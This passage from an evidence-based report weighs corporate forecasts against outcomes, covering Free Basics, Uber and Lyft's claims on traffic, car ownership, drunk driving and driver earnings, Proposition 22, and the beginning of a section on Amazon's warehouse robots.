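Facebook told India's telecoms regulator that "concrete evidence in India and throughout the world" supported the benefits of zero-rating, according to Digital Watch's *Facebook*. In February 2016 the regulator nevertheless banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on the website or app. It acted to protect net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike. It feared that users' "knowledge and outlook" would depend on the information on the chosen websites, as quoted in mobiForge's *India says no to Facebook's Free Basics*. The ban therefore isn't evidence that Free Basics failed to bring people online. But it led Reliance to shelve the service, which ended the chance to find out in the country with the most to gain.

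Elsewhere the programme kept growing, and by July 2017 it covered 63 countries. *Zero Rating & Internet Adoption* (2017), a Harvard workshop paper, noted that little research had evaluated such programmes. In late 2020 Ipsos (2021) polled 3,036 adults in Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru for Facebook and reported that 53% used free-data offers to look for work. That figure does not show how many found work, and the poll had no comparison group to show whether free data made any difference.

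By then Facebook was also investing in cables. In May 2020 it and seven partners announced one that would link 23 countries in Africa and the Middle East. Analysys Mason's *The Impact of Facebook's Connectivity Initiatives in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2020), completed before that announcement, estimated that the company's connectivity projects might bring the region more than $50 billion over five years. It acknowledged that such estimates were "fraught with difficulty".

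### Faster internet and jobs in Africa

The best evidence for the broader claim that internet access creates jobs also comes from research on undersea cables. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied 12 African countries as cables reached the coast. The new capacity helped places already near the national cable network and did little for places further away, so the economists compared employment changes in the two groups. Employment rose by roughly 3 to 13% more in places near the network, depending on the dataset. Workers with little schooling gained too, and there was little sign that jobs had simply moved from one place to another.

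The African result supports one step in Deloitte's reasoning, from access to employment, but not the size of the forecast. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* concluded that digital technologies were spreading rapidly, but that the growth, jobs and better services expected from them were not keeping up. The African result is also weak evidence for Free Basics, because new firms, higher productivity and more exports contributed to the gains in jobs, and a business can't export much using a slow set of free websites without email.

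Both poverty forecasts are **not yet testable**, so neither can be given a realised ratio. Deloitte's condition is still unmet in Africa, where well under half of people were online even in 2024, by the International Telecommunication Union's estimates. Strategy&'s condition was universal access by 2020, which the world did not reach. Facebook's narrower claim, that Free Basics brought people online, was **partly met**, because some users were new to the internet but most were not. Its claim that half of the newcomers soon paid for the full internet is **not yet testable**, because no outsider has checked it. Nobody has measured whether Free Basics itself lifted anyone out of poverty.

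## Uber and Lyft on traffic, car ownership and drunk driving

Uber and Lyft run phone apps that match passengers with nearby drivers, most of whom use their own cars. Both companies forecast that this service, called ride-hailing, would reduce traffic and free people from owning a car. The heads of Uber and Lyft named places and dates, and those dates have passed, whereas Facebook's consultants had tied their poverty forecasts to conditions that were never met. Both companies already operated in many cities when they made these claims, and were still expanding.

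### The forecasts

Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told a business audience in Boston on December 1, 2015 that he imagined "a world where there's no more traffic in Boston in five years". The audience laughed sceptically, according to WBUR's *Boston-Area Commuters Could Become Rush-Hour Uber Drivers, CEO Says* (2015). A city council deciding how to regulate Uber could reasonably have taken the remark as a forecast because it named a place and a timeframe, although "imagine" suggests an aspiration.

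Kalanick's reasoning relied on shared rides. UberPool, which had reached Boston that August, put passengers with similar routes in the same car, and he said that it accounted for nearly half of Uber's rides in San Francisco. He also planned to bring over a service from China that let commuters pick up a passenger on their own way to work. In both cases one car would replace two, with a "huge impact on congestion", according to the transcript in Boston College's *CEO Club Briefing* (2015). Kalanick had attached a condition to a similar claim that September: "If every car in San Francisco was Ubered, there'd be no traffic", as Ferenstein (2015) reported in *Can Uber End Traffic Jams?*

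Lyft's president and co-founder, John Zimmer, made the boldest claim about car ownership, predicting in a September 2016 essay that it would "all-but end in major U.S. cities" by 2025. He expected most city-dwellers to give up their cars once using self-driving taxis cost less than owning a car. He also predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

### San Francisco with and without ride-hailing

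Uber and Lyft had data on where their cars went that outsiders lacked. Greg Erhardt, a civil engineer at the University of Kentucky, asked them for data to study congestion, and they declined. FreightWaves' *Uber, Lyft, "biggest contributors" to traffic congestion in San Francisco* reports that they did offer figures on trips to and from train stations, but he turned the offer down because he thought companies shouldn't release only the data that suits them. California's regulator collected detailed trip records from both companies but had not given them to cities, according to WJCT's *Uber And Lyft Caused Major Traffic Uptick In San Francisco, Study Says*.

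In *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (2019), Erhardt, Roy and colleagues compared San Francisco's weekday traffic in late 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible, with its weekday traffic in late 2016, when ride-hailing made up 15% of vehicle trips within the city.

The researchers first reconstructed the trips. Passengers' apps showed the nearest available cars, so a program written at Northeastern University imitated phones all over the city and requested those locations every few seconds for six weeks. A car disappeared from the results when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the driver dropped the passenger off. The researchers inferred a trip between the points where the car disappeared and reappeared, and assumed the driver took the shortest route, allowing for traffic.

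The researchers then obtained road speeds for both years from a commercial supplier, based on measurements from vehicles with GPS. They averaged these speeds for stretches of road about three blocks long at five times of day.

The researchers used San Francisco's own travel model to estimate what traffic would have been in 2016 without ride-hailing. The model simulates the daily journeys of about 7.5 million people in the Bay Area. Planners had fitted it to conditions in 2010, so it contained no ride-hailing. The researchers gave it the actual population, jobs, roads and transit services of 2016. The city had gained about 71,000 residents and 158,000 jobs since 2010, so traffic would have grown even without Uber or Lyft.

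To connect speeds with numbers of cars, the team used a standard equation for the time it takes to drive along a road:

T = T₀ × (1 + α(V/C)^β)

T₀ is the time on an empty road, V is the volume of traffic, C is the road's capacity, and α and β are numbers fitted to the type of road. Solving for V gives the volume of traffic implied by a measured travel time. The team then tested how far the change in that volume on each stretch of road followed the change in volume in the city's model, the number of ride-hailing cars, and the number of pickups and drop-offs.

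The researchers estimated that each ride-hailing car added a net 0.69 cars to traffic, so ten ride-hailing cars replaced about three other cars. To estimate what traffic would have been in 2016 without Uber and Lyft, they set the ride-hailing terms in their model to zero.

| Average weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 4.92 million | 5.28 million (+7%) | 5.56 million (+13%) |
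| Hours of delay | 64,900 | 79,400 (+22%) | 105,400 (+62%) |
| Average speed (miles per hour) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |

Delay, the extra time vehicles spend on the road compared with free-flowing traffic, rose by about 40,500 hours. Ride-hailing accounted for 25,900 of those hours, or roughly two-thirds. It added only 5% to the miles driven, but delay grows much faster than traffic on a busy road. If each driver's delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, a common textbook assumption, 5% more cars add about 22% to each driver's delay and 28% to everyone's delay combined. Ride-hailing cars also add delay when they stop at the kerb.

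### Why shared rides did not help

Ride-hailing cars drive some distance without a passenger, either looking for work or on the way to a pickup. Erhardt and colleagues cite estimates that this accounts for 20% of their mileage in San Francisco and about 50% in New York. In surveys from several cities, between 43% and 61% of ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking or cycling, or would not otherwise have happened. Each pickup or drop-off on a major street disrupted the kerbside lane for an average of 145 seconds. This is more than twice as long as a passenger usually needs to get in or out, because the queue behind takes time to clear.

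A simple example shows why it is hard for pooling to offset this. Suppose 100 passengers each travel 4 miles alone in a ride-hailing car, and a fifth of the cars' mileage is empty, so the cars drive 500 miles in total. If half of the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, the service removes 200 miles of driving, and traffic grows by 300 miles. Now suppose the passengers are paired perfectly, so that 50 cars each carry two people along the same route. The cars drive 250 miles and replace 200, so traffic still grows by 50 miles. It would fall only if more than 62.5% of passengers had given up a car trip, and in the surveys that share was 39 to 57%.

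In practice, few rides were shared. Erhardt and colleagues had no figure for San Francisco, but studies elsewhere found that 13 to 20% of rides were pooled, and some of those carried no second passenger.

The commuter service that Kalanick described could have worked better, because its drivers were going to work anyway. Ride-sharing began with a similar idea. Schaller Consulting's *Recent Vehicle Ownership Trends in Large U.S. Cities* traces how the companies' case for less traffic changed. In 2012 a start-up called Sidecar, followed by Lyft and Uber, set out to fill empty seats on journeys that drivers were already making. But passengers wanted a better taxi, and some drivers wanted a full-time job. The companies then argued that pooled rides would cut traffic, but most people preferred to ride alone. Next, the companies argued that ride-hailing would lead people to own fewer cars. Bruce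 Schaller, who runs the consultancy, is a former New York City traffic official who favours limits on the number of ride-hailing cars, but the changes he describes fit what Kalanick and Zimmer said.

### Lyft's objection and other cities

Lyft objected that the San Francisco study overlooked growth in freight, commercial deliveries and tourism. The objection is partly right about deliveries. The city's model included extra lorry traffic from new jobs but not from any shift to online shopping, which the researchers had no data to measure. More delivery vans might also mean fewer shopping trips by car, so the direction of the error is unclear.

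The objection about tourism is weaker. Visitor numbers rose by 22%, but the researchers calculated that this might add at most 1% to trips within the city, many of them on foot or by transit. Any rival explanation must also account for where and when traffic got worse. Delay grew more than expected on the streets and at the hours with the most ride-hailing, especially in the evening, when there are fewer deliveries. A broader weakness is that the model assumes people made travel decisions in 2016 as they had in 2010. If habits changed for some other reason on the same streets at the same hours, the researchers would have wrongly attributed the extra delay to ride-hailing.

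San Francisco is dense and has good transit, so ride-hailing there can draw many passengers from buses and trains. Erhardt and colleagues expected similar results in comparable cities and possibly very different ones in smaller or more spread-out places. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2023) found support for this across American cities. Driving on main roads, wasted fuel and hours of delay all rose after ride-hailing arrived, and they rose more in larger cities and in those where more people had used transit or carpools.

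However, an earlier study by Li and colleagues found that Uber's arrival reduced congestion in American urban areas. Both studies compared cities by when ride-hailing launched, which is a crude measure because the number of rides after a launch varies enormously. Li's team also used yearly averages for whole metropolitan areas up to 2014, when the service was smaller, and such averages could hide added congestion downtown. The San Francisco study is more convincing because it measured the amount of ride-hailing on each street.

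Kalanick's deadline fell in December 2020, when the pandemic was keeping many Boston commuters at home, so a traffic count from that month would be poor evidence of Uber's effect. No comparable before-and-after study covers Boston, but the San Francisco result is the opposite of what he forecast, and the evidence from other large cities mostly agrees with it. The claim that ride-hailing would reduce traffic was **reversed**.

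Kalanick had also spoken of "no traffic" in San Francisco, which would have meant removing all 79,400 hours of weekday delay expected there in 2016 without ride-hailing. Ride-hailing instead added 25,900 hours, so the ratio of realised to claimed benefit was roughly −0.3. Nothing in San Francisco suggested that a partial switch to Uber would bring part of the benefit. Kalanick's defenders could reply that Uber never replaced every car, and simulations do show large benefits when everyone takes part and a central system assigns the rides. But nobody has tested that in a real city, and Kalanick had set a five-year timeline for Boston.

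By 2019 the companies had changed their emphasis. Both responded to Erhardt's study by telling FreightWaves that they supported congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads.

### Car ownership in 2025

Zimmer's forecast is easier to check because the Census Bureau asks households every year how many vehicles they have. In 2025, about 122.3 million of the country's 134 million households (91%) had at least one, according to Newsroom America's *California Leads U.S. in Electric Vehicle Ownership* (2026). The national figure includes suburbs and farms, which Zimmer's forecast did not cover, so figures for large cities are a fairer test.

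Even in New York, where cars are least necessary, about 45% of households had one in 2020–2024. Hunters Point Ledger's *Most NYC Households Don't Have a Car* (2026) puts the share without a car at 55.3%, about one percentage point higher than the 54.3% Governing published for 2009, before ride-hailing.

Glenn Mercer, a retired automotive researcher, compared the average number of cars per household in six metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2024. According to Gizmodo's *What Happened to Uber's Vision of an End to Car Ownership?*, the average didn't change in San Francisco, fell by 0.01 in New York and Chicago, and rose by 0.04 in Boston, 0.07 in Los Angeles and 0.10 in Dallas. These areas include suburbs, but Erhardt and colleagues also found little change within the city of San Francisco, where the average went from 1.08 in 2010 to 1.10 in 2016.

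None of these figures alone shows what would have happened without ride-hailing. Rising incomes might have pushed car ownership up if Uber and Lyft hadn't held it down. Schaller used a reasonable test for this, comparing central neighbourhoods with the city as a whole. Ride-hailing is much more common in and around downtown, so if it reduced car ownership, the trend there should have diverged from the citywide one. In the cities with the necessary data, central and citywide ownership moved together from 2006 to 2018, falling after the 2008 financial crisis and recovering in the following decade. None of the eight cities he studied had a fall in ownership larger than the survey's margin of error.

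There were some signs of the change Zimmer expected. Schaller (2019) found that in Seattle the number of households with no car, or with fewer cars than workers, grew by 23%. The number of households with fewer cars than workers also grew quickly in New York, San Francisco and Washington. But these households still owned cars, and the growth in their number accounted for at least half of the increase in vehicles in those cities. Barrios and colleagues found that new car registrations rose after ride-hailing arrived, possibly because some people bought cars to drive for the apps.

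Zimmer had pointed to young people as evidence that a change had begun. The share of Americans aged 20 to 24 with a driving licence fell from 92% in 1983 to 77% in 2014, which he took as a sign that they saw cars as a burden. A 2023 Brookings report, cited by Gizmodo, attributes young people's lower car ownership to their having less money, an explanation that is less promising for Lyft.

The forecast was **not met**, with a realised ratio of about 0. Zimmer wrote that people would give up their cars when self-driving fleets became cheaper than ownership, which still hasn't happened in most major cities. That condition doesn't excuse the failure, because he had also forecast that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides by 2021, and they didn't.

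### Drunk driving

Uber has also presented its service as a way to prevent drunk driving, since someone who has been drinking can open the app instead of driving home. Alcohol plays a part in nearly a third of American traffic deaths, so even a modest effect could save many lives. An Uber text that appears in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Additional research shows Uber's role in reducing drunk driving nationwide* says the service already prevents drunk driving and cites outside research as support. One example is a 2021 study of Houston, where injuries from vehicle collisions on Friday and Saturday nights fell by 23.8% after Uber arrived in 2014. That is a large drop, but results from one city can't show whether Uber has the same effect elsewhere.

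Earlier national studies had disagreed about whether ride-hailing made roads safer. Most used the date Uber entered each city, because that was public. Entry dates don't distinguish a city with fifty drivers from one with fifty thousand, or a downtown full of bars from a distant suburb where nobody uses the app. If the true effect is only a few per cent, errors of this size can easily hide it, and other local changes around the same time can bias the estimate in either direction.

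Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, showed that whether Uber is available in an area is a poor measure of how much people use ride-hailing there. They obtained Uber's own monthly figures for every census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood, and found that availability explained less than 3% of the variation in ride-hailing between tracts and over time. When they used Uber's entry dates to estimate its effect on traffic deaths, the results were inconsistent and not statistically significant.

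*Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* then replaced the dates with the amount of ride-hailing in each tract and compared it with federal records of fatal crashes from 2001 to 2016. The results were now consistent, showing that ride-hailing reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%. The reductions were concentrated at night and on weekends, when people drink most, which makes it more likely that ride-hailing caused them.

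These percentages come from applying the estimated effect to the number of rides in 2019. They imply 214 fewer alcohol-related deaths that year in the areas with ride-hailing, according to NBER's *Ridesharing's Effect on Alcohol-Related US Traffic Fatalities* (2021). The true number could be higher, because the economists had no data from Lyft, which had 14% of the market in 2016, and because police records miss some crashes that involve alcohol.

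A later version estimated a larger fall in total traffic deaths. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) gives a fall of 5.4% in areas where ride-hailing operates. Uber's text about the version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* gives 5.2%, or 627 lives saved in 2019. The title of Uber's text refers to drunk driving, but the 627 includes all kinds of road deaths.

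One weakness of the study is that Uber use was not randomly assigned, so roads in the neighbourhoods where it grew fastest may have become safer for other reasons, such as heavy drinkers moving away. Another is that the study depends on company data. Uber gave Anderson and Davis detailed records for a study of lives saved, but both Uber and Lyft refused Erhardt's request for data to study congestion. Anderson and Davis's estimate is still an independent measurement, and the death records came from the government, so the reliance on Uber's data is no particular reason to doubt it. But when a company chooses which questions outsiders can answer well, the evidence on its benefits is likely to be stronger than the evidence on its harms. This can make its overall record look better than it is, even if every published study is honest.

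Barrios and colleagues compared cities by launch date and reached the opposite conclusion about total deaths. *The Cost of Convenience* reports that fatal accidents and deaths rose by about 3% after ride-hailing arrived, among both pedestrians and people in vehicles. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago puts the increase at roughly 987 deaths a year. Barrios and colleagues attribute it to more driving, which fits the evidence on congestion.

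Ride-hailing might prevent drunk-driving deaths late at night and cause other deaths by adding traffic during the rest of the day. That can't fully reconcile the studies, because both estimated the effect on all traffic deaths, and one found a fall of about 5% while the other found a rise of 3%. Anderson and Davis have the better measure of ride-hailing, and their results were unstable when they used entry dates, which is a reason to doubt the 3% rise. But a citywide comparison can capture deaths that a neighbourhood comparison misses, such as when a driver heading to a downtown pickup hits someone several miles away.

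Uber's narrower claim, that it reduces drunk-driving deaths, was **met**. The best available evidence supports it, and the main contrary study covers all road deaths. Uber promised no particular reduction, so the claim was easy to meet and has no realised ratio. Its broader claim to have reduced total traffic deaths is **not yet testable**, because the two national studies disagree about the direction of the effect and outsiders can't get the trip records needed to settle it.

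## What drivers for Uber and other apps would earn

From May 2014 to August 2015, Uber also told prospective drivers on its website that the median yearly income of drivers on uberX, its basic service, was more than $90,000 in New York and $74,000 in San Francisco. In January 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that the actual medians were $61,000 and $53,000. These figures give realised ratios of 61 ÷ 90 = 0.68 for New York and 53 ÷ 74 = 0.72 for San Francisco.

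### Uber's own records

Those ratios are better than most in the earlier cases, but the claim is harder to excuse because it misreported current earnings rather than forecasting future ones. Uber held the payment records and could have checked its medians before publishing them. The FTC worked from Uber's data, according to *FTC Announces Settlement with Uber over Allegedly Deceptive Earnings Claims*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye.

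Part of the gap may come from the number of hours worked. The Register's *Uber coughs up $20m after 'lying about how much its drivers make'* (2017) reports that the FTC adjusted its medians to a 40-hour week. Uber's original figures covered drivers who worked at least 40 hours, according to The Billfold's *Uber Will Pay $20 Million Fine for Misstating Drivers’ Incomes* (2017). Some of those drivers presumably worked 50 hours or more, but at the hourly rate implied by the FTC's figure, the median New York driver would have had to work 59 hours a week to reach $90,000.

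The FTC also alleged that fewer than 10% of all drivers in the two cities earned the advertised sums. This is weaker evidence against Uber if "all drivers" includes people who drove for a few hours a week. Uber's hourly claims avoid this problem, but the FTC said that fewer than 10% of drivers in Boston and Philadelphia made the $25 an hour Uber advertised there.

Uber settled for $20 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing, so no court tested the FTC's figures. The commissioners had voted 2–1 to bring the case, with Maureen Ohlhausen dissenting. She argued that a median is not the only acceptable way to describe earnings that depend on effort, but Uber itself had called the yearly figures medians. She also argued that the FTC had left out some incentive payments, and including them could raise the ratios somewhat. In her view, the settlement payment also "far exceeds the best estimate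 of actual consumer harm", as quoted by BenefitsPRO (2017).

The FTC later mailed 88,799 refund cheques averaging $222.96. The average cheque was far smaller than the $29,000 a year by which New York drivers' earnings fell short of Uber's claim, but the harm to a driver misled by the advertisement was the difference between driving for Uber and taking the next best job. The FTC never alleged that drivers would have been better off elsewhere. The income claim was **partly met**, since drivers earned about 70% of what Uber stated.

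The FTC later objected to Lyft's earnings claims, although the figures were accurate. In 2021 Lyft advertised that drivers could earn "up to $44/hour" in San Francisco, a rate that about one driver in five had reached. The FTC's majority considered this deceptive because most drivers were unlikely to earn that much. Commissioner Ferguson disagreed (*Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). He argued that "up to" marks a ceiling and that ambitious recruits benefit from knowing what the top fifth earn. But he agreed that Lyft's "guarantees" were deceptive. One promised at least $975 for 45 rides over a weekend. Many drivers expected a bonus, but Lyft paid only the difference if their earnings fell short of $975.

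### Engaged time

In November 2020, California's voters had to judge a claim that centered on a similar top-up. Under a 2019 state law, app-based drivers counted as employees, who are entitled to the minimum wage for all their working time. The app companies responded with a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which made drivers independent contractors but pledged them at least 120% of the local minimum wage. The measure passed after the companies spent over $200 million promoting it, according to Leathley (2026) in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*. The companies' apps had been running in California for years, so they were making a claim about new pay rules rather than a new product.

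The 120% applies only to engaged time, which runs from the moment a driver accepts a request until the drop-off. It leaves out the wait for the next request. The companies also pay 30 cents, adjusted for inflation, for each mile driven during engaged time. The guaranteed sum is therefore:

guarantee = 1.2 × minimum wage × engaged hours + $0.30 × engaged miles

If a driver's pay over two weeks, without tips, falls below this sum, the company makes up the difference.

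*Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) found that passenger drivers spent about 30% of their shifts waiting. A guarantee of 120% of the minimum wage for the other 70% comes to 84% of the minimum wage for the whole shift. Even if 30 cents a mile covered all of a driver's expenses, the guarantee would reach the minimum wage only for someone who spent no more than a sixth of the shift waiting.

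Companies can reasonably argue for leaving out waiting time, because someone with the app open may be at home or driving for a competitor. Jacobs and colleagues reply that a firefighter gets paid between emergencies, and that Uber can offer prompt pickups only because drivers are waiting. Their data show that passenger drivers in California typically drove 29% of their miles while waiting for a request, so they weren't at home for at least some of that time.

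### One hour of driving

A hypothetical hour of driving in Los Angeles in early 2022, when the minimum wage there was $15, shows how much the definitions matter. The driver is logged on for 60 minutes, 40 of them engaged, and drives 24 miles, 17 of them while engaged. The company pays $22 and a passenger tips $2. Gross pay is what the driver receives, and net pay is that amount minus the costs of the car.

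| Way of counting | The invented hour | Median for California passenger drivers, from Jacobs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, per engaged hour, with tips | 24 ÷ ⅔ = $36.00 | $35.62 |
| Gross, per engaged hour, without tips | 22 ÷ ⅔ = $33.00 | $32.22 |
| Gross, per hour logged on, without tips | $22.00 | $21.61 |
| Net of 30 cents a mile, per hour logged on, without tips | 22 − 7.20 = $14.80 | Not reported |
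| Net of 58.5 cents a mile, per hour logged on, without tips | 22 − 14.04 = $7.96 | $7.12 |
| The same, as an equivalent employee's wage | 7.96 ÷ 1.19 = $6.69 | $5.97 |

The 58.5 cents was the IRS rate for business driving, which includes insurance, registration and depreciation. The last row accounts for the payroll taxes, rest breaks, sick pay and injury insurance that a California employer must cover, worth about 19% of wages.

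Proposition 22 guarantees this driver $12.00 for time (1.2 × $15 × ⅔ hour) and $5.10 for miles (17 × $0.30), or $17.10 in all. The company has already paid $22, so it owes nothing more and has kept its pledge of 120% of the minimum wage, even though the driver netted about half of the minimum wage after expenses. A driver who received only the guarantee would keep $9.90 if the car costs 30 cents a mile to run, or $3.06 at the federal mileage rate.

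### The rival estimates

The guarantee was a minimum. During the campaign, the companies' side also forecast what drivers would earn on average. A Lyft-funded study led by Christopher Thornberg of the University of California, Riverside, estimated $25.61 an hour for people who drove five hours a week and $27.58 for those who drove 15 or 30. Both figures were net of expenses and allowed for waiting time, according to the campaign's summary, Protect App-Based Drivers & Services' *Prop 22 would lead to hourly earnings well above California’s minimum wage*.

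The campaign claimed that this contradicted a 2019 estimate by Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, that drivers could earn as little as $5.64. It didn't, because $5.64 was a minimum and the other figure was an average. But in their reply, *The Effects of Proposition 22 on Driver Earnings* (2020), Jacobs and Reich raised more serious objections. Thornberg had taken his pay data from a Cornell study of Seattle, where drivers earned more than in most of California. His cost per mile left out most of the expense of owning a car, and he had ignored the miles drivers cover between passengers.

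Lyft had already funded another study, which put average net pay in California at about $20. Jacobs and Reich calculated that Uber's own projections implied average gross pay there of about $22. Thornberg therefore forecast higher pay after expenses than Uber's figures implied drivers were getting before expenses.

Two studies of Seattle in 2020 help explain why estimates can differ so much. The Cornell researchers estimated net pay at $23.25 an hour, while James Parrott and Reich estimated it at $11.43. Yet when the Cornell team counted all waiting time, their estimate of gross pay was $23.20, almost identical to Parrott and Reich's $23.32. About $2.60 of the $11.82 gap in net pay arose because the Cornell team counted only waits that ended in a ride. Nearly all the rest came from expenses, which the Cornell team estimated at 19 cents a mile and Parrott and Reich at 55 cents. The totals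 imply that the Cornell team also counted fewer miles.

After the vote, Jacobs and colleagues measured drivers' pay using 52,370 trips by 1,088 drivers in five metropolitan areas over two weeks in January 2022. The drivers had recorded their trips on Gridwise, an app independent of the companies. The median passenger driver in California netted $7.12 an hour before tips and $9.09 with them. The net figures for all five areas come from only 434 drivers because DoorDash's data lacked shift times. The researchers think drivers who track their earnings may earn more than average.

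The coalition that had publicised Thornberg's forecast then commissioned *Economic Impact of App-Based Rideshare and Delivery Network Platforms in California, 2023* (Lewin, Hamm and Kim, 2025) from Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy separate from the university. The report used records from Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart and found average earnings of $37.40 an hour.

| Estimate for California | Who paid for it | What it measures | Dollars per hour |
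|---|---|---|---|
| Thornberg's forecast, 2020 | Lyft | Average net pay, allowing for waiting | 25.61 to 27.58 |
| Jacobs and Reich, 2019 estimate defended in 2020 | Not stated | The least that the guarantee was worth, as an employee's wage | 5.64 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2024 | Ford Foundation | Median net pay of passenger drivers for all time logged on, without tips | 7.12 |
| Lewin and colleagues, 2025 | The companies' coalition | Average gross pay for engaged time, with tips, for rides and deliveries | 37.40 |

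Most of the $30.28 gap between the last two estimates comes from differences in definition. Measured in nearly the same way as the industry figure (gross, with tips, per engaged hour, for rides and deliveries together), the median in Jacobs and colleagues' data was $32.02. That is $24.90 above the $7.12 estimate, a difference that makes up 82% of the gap. The other $5.38 reflects different drivers, a later year and the use of an average, which high earners pull up. Uber's published median for late 2023 works out at about $29.20 on the same gross measure, so the drivers in the Berkeley sample don't seem to be unusually poorly paid.

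For passenger drivers, leaving out tips lowers the median by $3.40 an hour, counting waiting time by another $10.61, and subtracting expenses by another $14.49. The cost of running a car therefore makes the largest difference. Lewin and colleagues state clearly that $37.40 is gross pay for engaged time, but they suggest in a footnote that drivers would still net more than $33.60 if expenses took 10% of their earnings. That 10% is too low, because even at Proposition 22's rate of 30 cents a mile, the driving that Jacobs and colleagues recorded would cost passenger drivers about 30% of their gross pay and delivery drivers about 18%. Lewin and colleagues also report 7.1 million trips for $10 billion in earnings, or about $1,400 a trip. The trip count must be wrong, although the hourly figure doesn't depend on it.

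A more careful study for Uber, HR&Advisors' *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (2025), estimated a cost between the extremes, at 33 to 35 cents a mile in Chicago, Philadelphia and Portland. This covers fuel, maintenance, wear and the other costs that driving for Uber adds. The study's estimates of net pay, $21 to $23 an hour, include tips but exclude any time spent waiting that didn't end in a ride.

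The right cost depends on the driver. For people who drive a few hours a week in the family car, 33 cents is reasonable, because they would pay for insurance and registration anyway. The federal rate suits people who bought a car for the job. Lewin and colleagues report that nearly 70% of drivers worked fewer than five engaged hours a week, but their averages include weeks without any driving and treat each app separately. The typical account may well belong to a casual driver, but in Jacobs and colleagues' data, people who drove at least 20 hours a week provided 79% of passenger trips.

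If driving cost 33 cents a mile, the median passenger driver in Jacobs and colleagues' data would have netted roughly $13.60 an hour before tips and $16 with them. Thornberg's forecast therefore has a realised ratio of 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how costs and tips are treated. The campaign had used the forecast to promise pay "well above" the minimum wage, which was $15 to $16.32 in the two Californian areas. That claim was **not met** for passenger drivers, who earned about the minimum wage at best.

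These earnings figures don't measure what Proposition 22 changed. Passenger drivers netted $7.12 before tips in California, compared with $10.64 in Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and only 5% of Uber's drivers received a top-up in the period studied. The guarantee did much more for delivery workers. Two-thirds of DoorDash's drivers received top-ups, and delivery workers netted $5.93 before tips in California, compared with $0.48 elsewhere. But these places differ in fares, costs and pay rules, so they are a poor guide to what Californian drivers would have earned without Proposition 22. A better comparison would be with California if its drivers were employees, but nobody can now test the companies' warning that this would destroy hundreds of thousands of jobs.

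### Who checks the pledge

No outsider has been able to establish whether the companies pay everything they owe under Proposition 22. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't measure engaged miles precisely enough to tell. The Markup's *California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law* (2024) found that no state agency was enforcing the measure. The department that handles wage claims said it had no jurisdiction because the state's Supreme Court had upheld the law in July 2024, which meant drivers were not employees. The attorney general's office said it sues companies that break the law systematically but doesn't decide individual complaints. Of 54 claims workers had filed over Proposition 22, at least 32 were unresolved.

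CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, asked the four largest companies how many workers had received top-ups. Only Lyft answered the question, saying that 85% of its California drivers had received at least one by the end of 2023. This is compatible with the 5% for Uber because Uber's figure covers a much shorter period. Uber said that it had "invested" more than $1 billion in Proposition 22 benefits but wouldn't break the sum down.

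Drivers have caught at least one failure. The mileage payment was supposed to rise with inflation every year, but for two years it didn't. The state treasurer's office had not published the new rates, and did so only after two drivers repeatedly pressed it. The back pay was potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars. As a promise about conduct, the pledge as a whole is **not yet testable**, but the companies did not keep this part of it on time.

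Lyft's settlement with California doesn't resolve the question. In October 2026 the company agreed to pay $272.5 million, the largest wage-and-hour settlement in the state's history, according to KTVU's *Lyft to pay $272.5M in California driver misclassification lawsuit* (2026). The money covers 2016 to 2020, before Proposition 22 took effect. KQED's *Lyft Agrees to $272 Million Wage Theft Lawsuit as Uber Fights On* reported that Uber is still fighting its case. In the opinion piece *New York protects gig workers. California does not*, Peterson (2026) expects the Lyft settlement to be the last of its kind. He contrasts it with New York City's $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September 2026, which also set up a worker-led programme to monitor the company's future compliance.

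California's drivers may soon have better ways to check their pay. In July 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, announced an audit of whether app companies comply with people's rights to their own data, including records that affect drivers' earnings (*California Privacy Protection Agency launches first sectoral audit targets gig economy platforms*, 2026). In September the state's labour relations board certified a union for Uber and Lyft drivers. The union plans to survey drivers before negotiating its first contract, and the drivers Leathley interviewed said pay was their top priority.

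## Amazon's warehouse robots and worker safety

Whether Amazon's robots make its warehouses safer depends on which injuries are counted. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, for $775 million in 2012, according to Fortune (2025). On Cyber Monday in 2014, Amazon's operations chief, Dave Clark, unveiled a warehouse in Tracy, California, where robots carried racks of goods across the floor. "It's better for everybody," he said, according to *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation by Reveal, the Center for Investigative Reporting's news outlet.

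That remark is too vague to score, but later ones were clearer. Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, tweeted in May 2019 that the robots "make those jobs better and safer". In a television interview that September, he gave the reason that people "don't have to walk as far". PBS NewsHour's *Leaked records show Amazon misled public on warehouse safety* (2020) includes part of the interview. Amazon was still adding robots, but it already had more than 100,000 in 26 warehouses, according to *Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers* (2019). Wilke was therefore describing the present, and Amazon could have checked his claim against its own injury records.

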